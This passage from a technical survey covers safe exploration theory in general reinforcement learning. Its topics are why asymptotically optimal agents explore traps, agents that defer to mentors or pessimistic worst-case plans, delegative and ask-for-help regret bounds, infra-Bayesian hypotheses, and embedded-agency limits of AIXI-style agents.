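The proof doesn't extend to a growing horizon. Predictions for any fixed number of steps eventually become accurate, but predictions for the next $t$ steps at age $t$ may never do so. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal in the class of computable environments. In 20 × 20 mazes, a simplified Inq that looked six steps ahead did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling.

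### Trying everything, including the traps

An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore even traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) worked out the consequences for the agent in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to a recognizable situation from which some computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. A situation is recognizable if a program can tell from the history whether the agent is in it. For a strongly optimal agent, with probability one, every event either happens or is not accessible infinitely often. The theorem relies on the No Heaven Assumption, which says that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever.

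Suppose a robot keeps returning to the edge of a cliff, where stepping forward destroys it with probability 0.1, and that it has stepped forward twice, survived, and never does so again. A second environment behaves like the true one until the third step forward, then gives reward 1 forever. The robot's history is the same in both. In the second environment, the best attainable value at the edge is 1, but the robot's own value eventually stays below 1 by a fixed margin. Because this gap recurs at every later visit to the edge, the robot is not strongly optimal in the second environment, which is computable if the true one is.

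The same argument works for any number of steps forward, so a strongly optimal robot takes infinitely many unless it is destroyed first. The probability of surviving 44 steps is below 1%. For plans of several moves, the proof adds one move at a time. For example, an agent that makes the first two moves infinitely often must also make the third infinitely often.

For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations that recur at a positive fraction of all steps. Cohen and colleagues add that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all try everything even without the No Heaven Assumption. Kim and Lee's model-free agent is also in danger, although it aims only to be nearly optimal. Its exploration rate never falls, so if the rate is 0.001 and one of two actions is fatal, the agent takes that action within 2,000 steps on average.

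"Incapacitated" in the title refers to the case where the event stops being accessible. The robot would have to lose the ability to reach the cliff, because the fall remains accessible as long as the robot could walk back in, say, 500 steps. Cohen and colleagues consider losing such access a serious loss for an advanced agent in the real world, though they wouldn't call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself.

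The theorem puts no limit on when the disaster happens, so an agent could do useful work for a very long time first. The result also depends on the size of the environment class. The proof requires an environment with a reward behind the third step forward, another with one behind the fourth, and so on. If a designer could justify excluding these environments, the agent would have no reason to keep stepping forward, but the class of all computable environments contains them all.

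### The case for not exploring

Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring. One of the three researchers recalls a similar choice from childhood, when he wondered whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although he knew he might be missing a great deal.

In the earlier example of an irreversible lever, the first pull fixes the reward at 1 forever in one environment and at 0 forever in the other. The Bayesian agent doesn't pull it and keeps its safe reward of ½. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments must eventually pull the lever, because otherwise its reward would stay ½ below the optimum in the first environment.

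Exploration can also be a poor choice when nothing is dangerous. In an example from the 2020 paper, one action always gives a reward of ½, while the other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of ½ to that step never coming, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with ½ for always taking the first, so exploring early is worthwhile. If a trial at step 100 fails, the agent assigns a probability of only 1/103 to the reward of 1 ever becoming available. Another trial is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the second action again.

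As the dogmatic prior showed, this defence of AIXI is only as strong as the reasons for the prior. Bayes-optimality doesn't keep an agent out of traps either. An agent that gives the good environment a probability of 60% pulls the irreversible lever, even though it gives ruin a probability of 40%.

The Bayesian view is therefore a good reason to stop aiming for asymptotic optimality, but it makes the agent's safety depend on beliefs the agent can't safely test. Children have the same problem, and Cohen and colleagues observe that parents keep a child's surroundings nearly free of traps for years, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck.

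### Deferring to a mentor

The 2020 paper proposes an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It has a mentor, who could be a human, to choose actions on its behalf when it defers. Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and it estimates how much it would learn about both if the mentor acted for the next $m$ steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer, by a formula much like Inq's. When it doesn't defer, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

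With probability one, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero, and in the long run its value is at least as high as the mentor's. An agent could trivially match the mentor by always deferring, but Mentee does it while deferring less and less. The theorems give no rate for either result. They require a bounded horizon, priors with finite entropy, and positive prior weight on both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, and Mentee can outperform it.

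The guarantee compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's own history, so it disregards past mistakes, as asymptotic optimality does. In the two-door example, Mentee may choose a door without asking first. At the first step it has no earlier plans to continue, and the formula limits the probability of deferring to 0.645. Mentee therefore picks a door itself at least 35% of the time, and with equal weights on the two environments its choice is no better than chance. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself by acting on a wrong prediction.

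Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 maze in which each tile had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps. The comparison favors Mentee, since only Mentee could consult the mentor.

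A mentor who demonstrates needs to know less than a supervisor who vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer a veto if the supervisor can recognize every danger in time. But some dangerous sequences of actions may be so complicated that a person would never carry them out and would not recognize the danger when an agent started one.

### Planning for the worst plausible environment

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address the danger that remains when Mentee acts alone. Their agent selects environments in descending order of posterior weight until their total weight exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent instead plans for the best case.

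Suppose three environments have weights 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. A safe action has value 0.5 in all of them, and a risky action has values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The risky action has the higher weighted average, 0.66, so a Bayesian agent takes it. With $\beta = 0.9$, the pessimistic agent considers the first two environments and takes the safe action, because its worst case is 0.5 and the risky action's is 0.1. With $\beta = 0.6$, it considers only the first environment and takes the risky action.

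The agent decides whether to ask by drawing an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculating how well that mentor would do in that environment. It asks if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is 0. With two equally likely doors and $\beta = 0.9$, each door has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent asks the mentor before opening either.

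As with Mentee, the agent's own policy eventually has at least as high a value as the mentor's, and the probability of asking tends to zero at an unknown rate. These results require geometric discounting, positive prior weight on both the true environment and the mentor's policy, and actual rewards that stay above some positive number.

The main new result is about safety. Let $E$ be any event that has not yet happened, such as some catastrophe. Let $\mu_E$ be an environment that behaves like the true one, $\mu$, until $E$ happens, and then gives reward 0 forever. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ by its own action is at most

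$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. The proof uses the same kind of environment as the dogmatic prior, this time to protect the agent. Until $E$ happens, nothing the agent sees distinguishes $\mu_E$ from $\mu$, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. As long as the weight of $\mu_E$ is above $1-\beta$, it is among the environments the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The weight of $\mu_E$ could fall if the weight of $\mu$ does, but the probability that the weight of the true environment ever drops to a $c$-th of its starting value is at most $1/c$.

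It is enough for the agent's class to contain $\mu_E$, so the designers don't have to describe the catastrophe or even think of it beforehand. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by using all environments that programs can compute within certain limits on time and memory, which covers every event that a program can detect within corresponding limits.

But the weight of $\mu_E$ may be tiny. If it is 0.001, then $\beta = 0.99999$ keeps the risk below 1%. If describing the environment and the event takes 120 bits, the weight is about $2^{-120}$, and the same guarantee requires $1-\beta$ below $10^{-38}$. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act alone at first can raise the weight of the true environment. This can compensate for the bits that describe the environment, but not for those that describe the event.

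The agent can't treat every unprecedented event as a catastrophe, since even reaching step 1,000 is unprecedented. The weights add up to one, so with $\beta = 0.99999$ fewer than 100,000 environments can have enough weight for the bound to be informative. Pessimism also discourages harmless or useful novelty if the corresponding environment has enough weight.

The safety result doesn't cover actions the mentor takes, so it is useful only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause the catastrophe. The agent can still behave differently from the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin at every step, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives ½, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of $\beta$.

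### Delegating unless an action is known to be safe

None of these results limits the reward lost over the agent's whole life. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had proved such a limit for a much smaller class of finitely many candidate environments, each a Markov decision process with finitely many states. Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor. Each hypothesis describes both an environment and how the advisor would behave in it.

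The algorithm is a careful version of Thompson sampling:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior, and follow its optimal policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it in the current state according to every remaining hypothesis. If not, delegate.
3. Discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

The advisor must never take an action that reduces the attainable long-run value, and must take an optimal action with at least some probability $\varepsilon$ in every state. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe. In the two-door example, the advisor would open a different door under each hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The advisor's choice shows the agent which environment it is in, without reducing the attainable long-run value.

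For $N$ hypotheses, $A$ actions and discount factor $\gamma$, the regret, measured in discounted value on the scale from 0 to 1, is at most

$$C\,\Bigl(N^6 \ln N\,\bigl(\tfrac1\varepsilon + A\bigr)(\tau+1)\Bigr)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\tau$ is roughly the number of steps' worth of reward that a mistake short of a trap can cost. With high probability, the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. A horizon 10,000 times as long therefore allows ten times as many questions and makes the regret bound ten times smaller. The designer has to set the length of the intervals and the threshold for a particular discount factor in advance.

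Because the bound is on regret, an agent that entered a trap would not count as successful. The advisor can be far from optimal. On a slot machine, where no action has permanent effects, even an advisor who acts at random meets the assumption. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 9$, and taking $C$ as 1, the bound falls below 1 only if $1/(1-\gamma)$ is above 300 million.

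### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) doesn't use Bayesian beliefs, because calculating them is usually infeasible in complex environments. At each step, the agent sees an input, such as a point in $n$-dimensional space describing its situation, and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff, which the agent never observes, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the mentor's probability minus the agent's.

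They assume that advice carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. Under this assumption, doing what the mentor would do in a situation at distance $D$ reduces the payoff by at most $LD$, for some constant $L$.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose there are two actions, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $L = 1$. Divide the interval into 30,000 sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle of the section. The agent cannot use what it learns in one section to work out which action is safe in another. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps therefore has to guess in at least 29,000 sections. About half of its guesses are wrong, and each wrong action has, on average, a 1/120,000 chance of causing catastrophe. The agent has about a 2%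 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. In general, if the share of steps at which an agent asks tends to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, its worst-case regret tends to 1.

The agent therefore also has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class must be learnable from examples in a standard sense. (For some classes, the inputs must also be somewhat random rather than chosen by an adversary.) The algorithm keeps a weight for each of finitely many policies that approximate the class. At random steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. At other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights. This keeps mistakes rare. To keep each mistake small, the algorithm follows the policy's advice only if the mentor chose the same action in a past situation that is close enough to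 the current one. Otherwise it asks.

If the two doors were the agent's first input, it would have no past situation to compare them with, so it would ask for help. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its regret after $T$ steps is at most $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of steps at which it asks for help is at most $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$.

Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when actions are irreversible. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can, under similar assumptions, in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and no resets. They showed that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every problem of the earlier kind also has low regret in these processes, without modification. The regret grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the loss per step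 tends to zero. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help also tends to zero.

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor from the same starting state and let each follow its own path, so the agent gets no credit for doing its best inside a trap. For this reason, they object to asymptotic optimality and to Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantees. Kosoy's agent can become optimal with a mediocre advisor, while theirs only approaches its mentor's performance. If the mentor eventually causes a catastrophe, the 2024 guarantee becomes trivial in the long run, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications without a reliably safe mentor.

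The rates depend heavily on the number of dimensions. The table gives the bounds for a million steps, without constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Regret, 2024 setting | Share of steps with questions, 2024 setting | Regret per step, 2025 setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 53% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 |

With ten dimensions, the share of questions would fall to 10% only after $10^{42}$ steps. The bounds describe the worst case, and a real agent might need far less help. But describing a surgeon's or a driver's situation probably takes many more than ten numbers.

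The 2025 theorem is hard to apply to general reinforcement learning because of local generalization. The theorem allows infinitely many states, so the whole history could serve as the state, but for any two histories, some computable environment makes it disastrous to treat them alike. A distance measure that suited all computable environments would therefore have to place any two histories far apart. Every situation would then be unfamiliar, and the agent would have to ask for help at every step.

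## 2020–2026: when the true environment is outside the class

Most of the guarantees so far require the agent's class to contain the true environment. Even the pessimistic agent that asks a mentor for help must give the true environment positive weight from the start. The guarantees also treat the agent as separate from its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) would like a theory of rational belief for agents that are part of their world, with foundations as strong as Bayesian theory provides for agents outside it.

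An agent of this kind can hardly meet the first requirement. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of models containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world is far more computationally complex than the agent. Even AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, has a class too small to include a world that contains a second AIXI.

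### A Bayesian agent without the true model

Suppose that at every step an agent bets on heads, bets on tails or passes, and then sees a coin land. The reward is 1 for a correct bet, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for passing. The agent has only two models, in which the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. In fact the coin is fair, so the agent should always pass.

Under each model, the best action is a bet worth 0.6, so the agent passes only while it is unsure which model is right. A head multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 1.5, and a tail divides them by 1.5. If the agent starts with even odds, it passes only while the numbers of heads and tails differ by at most two. In a million tosses this happens about 4,000 times on average. At nearly all other steps the agent expects more than 0.55 from its bet but gets 0.5 on average.

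The agent's posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one wrong model and near-certainty in the other. When heads lead by 20, the odds for the first model are above 3,000 to 1, but with probability one, tails will eventually lead by 20.

If the coin instead lands heads with probability 0.51, the excess of heads over tails grows without limit and the posterior settles on the first model. The agent then bets on heads forever, expecting to win 60% of its bets but winning only 51%.

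In both cases the agent keeps misestimating the value of its own policy. On-policy value convergence rules this out only when the true environment has positive prior weight.

A weaker guarantee for prediction still holds. Dominance holds for every sequence, whatever produced it, so the mixture gives any run of tosses at least half the probability that the better of the two models gives it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the models as experts and the posterior as the agent's trust in them, with a bound on how much more the agent can lose than any expert. For Solomonoff's predictor, the experts include every computable predictor. But the bound limits only forecasting errors, and in the coin example both models' forecasts lead to bad bets.

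### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different kind of hypothesis in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of environments. It is true if the actual environment belongs to the set, so it can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it" can be true even if no program generates the odd-numbered bits. Brittany Gelb's 2025 introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, presents the approach as a way to handle cases where the agent does not or cannot initially consider the true environment possible.

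The agent assigns no probabilities to the environments within a set. It judges each policy by the policy's lowest value across the set and follows the one whose lowest value is highest. If the set has one member, the agent maximizes expected reward as usual.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the difference with a classic experiment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black equally, but they value both less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability $q$ of red explains this, because the two bets would be worth $100q$ and $100(1-q)$ dollars, which always add to $100. If $q$ may lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet is worth $40 in the worst case.

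*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two levers. At every step, an unknown, possibly hostile process chooses anew each lever's probability of giving a reward of 1. The probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent pulls the second lever and can count on an average reward of at least 0.4.

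The infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling the second lever even if the first always had probability 0.7 and the second 0.4, and would then average 0.3 less reward per step than it could. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since a hostile process could make the first lever attractive and then change it. A Bayesian agent certain of those probabilities would pull the first lever, and might get 0.3 while the second was yielding 0.8. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the intervals would also choose the second lever. The two approaches differ if the first interval is widened to run from 0.3 to 1. The Bayesian agent with the uniform prior then chooses the first lever, whose mean probability is 0.65 against 0.6 for the second, while the infra-Bayesian agent stays with the second.

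Learning requires a special update rule, because an agent that just recalculated its worst case after each observation could abandon a good plan. Suppose a bell rings with probability ½. If it doesn't ring, the agent gets a reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. If it rings, the agent chooses between a risky action, which gives 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2, and a safe action, which gives 0.4 in both. Planning to take the risky action has an expected reward of ½ in both environments. Planning to take the safe one has an expected reward of 0.7 in the first and 0.2 in the second, so the risky plan has the better worst case. But once the bell rings, the risky action's worst case is 0 and the safe action's is 0.4, so the agent would switch to the safe one.

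The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by recording, for each environment, the expected reward from the outcomes that did not occur. In this example, that reward is ½ for environment 1 and 0 for environment 2. Adding these amounts when comparing actions restores the original values, so the agent keeps to its plan. With only one environment, the added amount is the same for every action, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

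Aryal and colleagues also measured how much reward an agent loses by being pessimistic. In their simulation, one lever gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and in "risky" worlds the better lever occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior put the share at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%, against 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the right prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent with the right prior. A regret of 39.6 is what an agent would accumulate by pulling the worse lever 99 times in a safe world. Every agent's class included the true world, so the experiment tests the effect of a badly chosen prior rather than a missing model.

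### Regret against a guaranteed value

An agent with several hypotheses still has to learn which of them are true. Let $M(a)$ be the set of outcome distributions that hypothesis $M$ allows after action $a$. Appel and Kosoy define the regret of policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds as

$$\max_{\theta \text{ allowed by } M}\Bigl(T\cdot\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}^\pi_\theta\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

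The first term is the total reward an agent could guarantee if it knew $M$. The second is the reward the policy earns in the actual environment $\theta$, which may respond to everything that has happened so far.

If regret is low for every hypothesis, the agent's average reward is at least about as high as the best guarantee among the true hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that the second lever always pays with probability at least 0.4, and another is that the first always pays with probability at least 0.6. If both are true, the agent's average reward must approach 0.6 or more. The agent in the earlier example had nothing to learn because it had only one hypothesis.

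This standard is weaker than ordinary regret. If a single hypothesis contains both versions of the two doors, the best an agent can guarantee is ½, by tossing a coin. The agent then has no regret, although it opens the wrong door half the time. Appel and Kosoy defend the standard by citing a result about Markov decision processes with sets of possible transition probabilities. In some of these processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

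Kosoy's 2024 thesis covers repeated choices in which the allowed sets depend roughly linearly on unknown parameters. In one example, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a small town. The expected total number of leisure trips is unknown but stable, while the split between the beach and the cinema varies with the weather, the films and the lights. After $N$ days, the regret relative to the best constant setting under the worst allowed driver behaviour is of order $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors.

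Appel and Kosoy's more general method estimates outcomes with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that trades against the market whenever the odds fall outside what the hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the contradictions must fade. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm then chooses actions that either earn enough reward or help distinguish the remaining hypotheses.

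With $N$ hypotheses and failure probability $\delta$, the estimation error, a squared distance of at most 1 per round, totals at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$. For a million hypotheses and $\delta = 0.01$ that is about 19, however many rounds there are. This bound does not include the loss from exploration.

For processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, in which hypotheses give only sets of transition probabilities, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order

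$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. On a common reward scale and without constants or logarithms, the new bound is smaller only once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. The method is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$.

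These results are far from covering all computable environments. They require a hypothesis class that is finite or that finitely many hypotheses can approximate well. They also apply only to repeated rounds or episodes, where the agent's earlier actions do not affect the value that a true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy's thesis leaves the extension to environments with a persistent state to future work.

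Allowing sets of environments as hypotheses cannot overcome the older impossibility results. An ordinary environment is a set with one member, so a class that includes every computable environment this way also includes the two doors as separate hypotheses, and no policy has sublinear regret for both.

Appel and Kosoy argue that partial hypotheses may be much easier to specify than complete models. For example, a robot tidying a room could use exact probabilities for the objects it moves and a set of possibilities for the people around it. The argument seems plausible in that case, but a hypothesis that rules out very little supports only weak guarantees. A hypothesis that guarantees a self-driving car will arrive safely would have to rule out everything other drivers might do to prevent it, and could be nearly as hard to find as a complete model. No theorem establishes how much detail useful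 partial hypotheses need.

### What missing probability means

Under AIXI's prior, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two ways to interpret the missing probability.

The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, meaning the interaction ends and no more rewards follow. Wyeth and Hutter instead interpret it as ignorance about how the history continues. Under their interpretation, it could belong to any continuation, so the prior represents a set of complete probability distributions. The agent then values a policy by its worst case over that set, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does.

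If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the two readings give the same value, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. The standard value of AIXI is therefore consistent with both readings.

They disagree in an example where action 1 gives reward 1 and action 2 gives reward 2. Each time the agent chooses action 2, the interaction ends with probability ½ before the reward arrives. The discount weight of step $t$ is $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 has value 1. If ending means death, always choosing action 2 has value

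$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \tfrac23$$

so action 1 is better. If ending means ignorance, the worst continuation pays 1 at every step, since no lower reward exists. Always choosing action 2 then has value $1 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac43$, and it is better.

Under the death reading, adding a constant to every reward can also change the best policy. Subtracting 1 from both rewards lowers the value of action 1 to 0 and that of action 2 to ⅓, which reverses their order. Under the ignorance reading, both values fall by 1. The earlier remark that shifting rewards does not change the optimal policy therefore holds only if no probability is missing or missing probability means ignorance. If all rewards are negative, the agent prefers to die under the death reading.

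The choice also affects computability. Suppose the possible rewards are 0 and −1, and some program has not yet printed its next percept. Under the death reading, the current estimate counts 0 for everything after that point, so it has to fall if the program later prints −1. Under the ignorance reading, the estimate counts −1 from the start, so further output can only raise it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, under the ignorance reading, values are semicomputable from below if the utility function is continuous and both it and the history probabilities are semicomputable from below. The utility function can score whole histories and need not be a sum of rewards. Under the death reading, values can fail to be semicomputable from below even when these conditions hold.

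This doesn't make AIXI itself easier to compute, since the earlier approximation within $\varepsilon$ already works with limit computable values.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. A third option is to rescale the probabilities, as Solomonoff did, but they have not found a philosophical justification for a particular way of doing so.

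### Treating actions as part of the data

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have each hypothesis predict actions as well as percepts, as in the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI.

The agent's past actions can then change its beliefs about what a lever pays. Suppose the left lever always pays ½. In hypothesis A, the right lever pays 1 and the agent pulls the left lever with probability 0.5. In hypothesis B, the right lever pays 0 and the agent pulls the left lever with probability 0.9. Pulling the left lever would not change AIXI's odds between the two payouts. But if joint AIXI starts with even odds, ten pulls of the left lever make B about 357 times as likely as A. When it considers pulling the right lever, it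 counts that action as evidence for A, but the odds are still about 71 to 1 that the right lever pays nothing.

Joint AIXI's policy is also probably too hard to compute for any hypothesis in its class to describe exactly, so its history comes from outside that class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what the mixture learns if an adversary picks the actions. In their test environment, the reward is binary and equals the action.

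For some action sequences, the joint mixture never reliably learns that each reward repeats the action before it. Its probability for the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed level under 1. This is Hutter's 2009 puzzle about even-numbered bits that repeat the bit before, with actions as the odd-numbered bits and rewards as the even-numbered ones. AIXI's ordinary mixture does learn the rule, because it gives the environment a positive weight that no choice of actions can reduce.

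Rescaling the probabilities helps here, as it did in prediction. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled joint mixture learns to predict the next percept in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. They think the result probably does not extend to random environments, but the question is open.

None of this proves that joint AIXI fails, because the bad action sequences come from an adversary and joint AIXI may never produce one. Meulemans and colleagues read the model as an illustration of what can go wrong rather than as a proposal. Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective oracles, which put the agent back inside its own class, but note that the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power.

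The separation of agent and environment also fails if the environment can inspect the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing 1. The closed box contains 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, the expected payoff is $10\alpha$ for taking one box and $11 - 10\alpha$ for taking both, so one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. Aryal and colleagues' agent evaluates whole policies and chooses correctly. But they give it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so this does not test whether it could learn them.

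### Agents smaller than their world

A physical agent can use only part of the world for memory and computation, a limit that self-prediction alone doesn't impose. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models such an agent as a finite machine running inside a larger computation. One possible world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so a finite patch of it can contain an agent.

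Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the outside world can affect an agent's internal state only through the agent's inputs, the agent is equivalent to one interacting with a partially observable process with a countably infinite number of states. The usual separation between agent and environment therefore follows from this condition. A robot does not satisfy the condition if something outside it can overwrite its memory directly.

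Finite memory remains a limit even then. An agent with 1,000 binary cells has $2^{1000}$ internal states. If an environment repeatedly gives it a random 1,001-bit code to reproduce later, the agent must fail at least half the time, because there are twice as many codes as states. An agent with unlimited memory could succeed every time. So no finite machine can be even weakly optimal in all computable environments, however it explores.

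Lewandowski and colleagues propose a different goal for such agents, interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and argue that an agent pursuing this goal must keep learning. In their experiments, deep networks with nonlinear units struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as their capacity grew. They do not try to recover reward guarantees, and their theorems do not establish whether pursuing interactivity leads to useful behaviour in a world with rewards.
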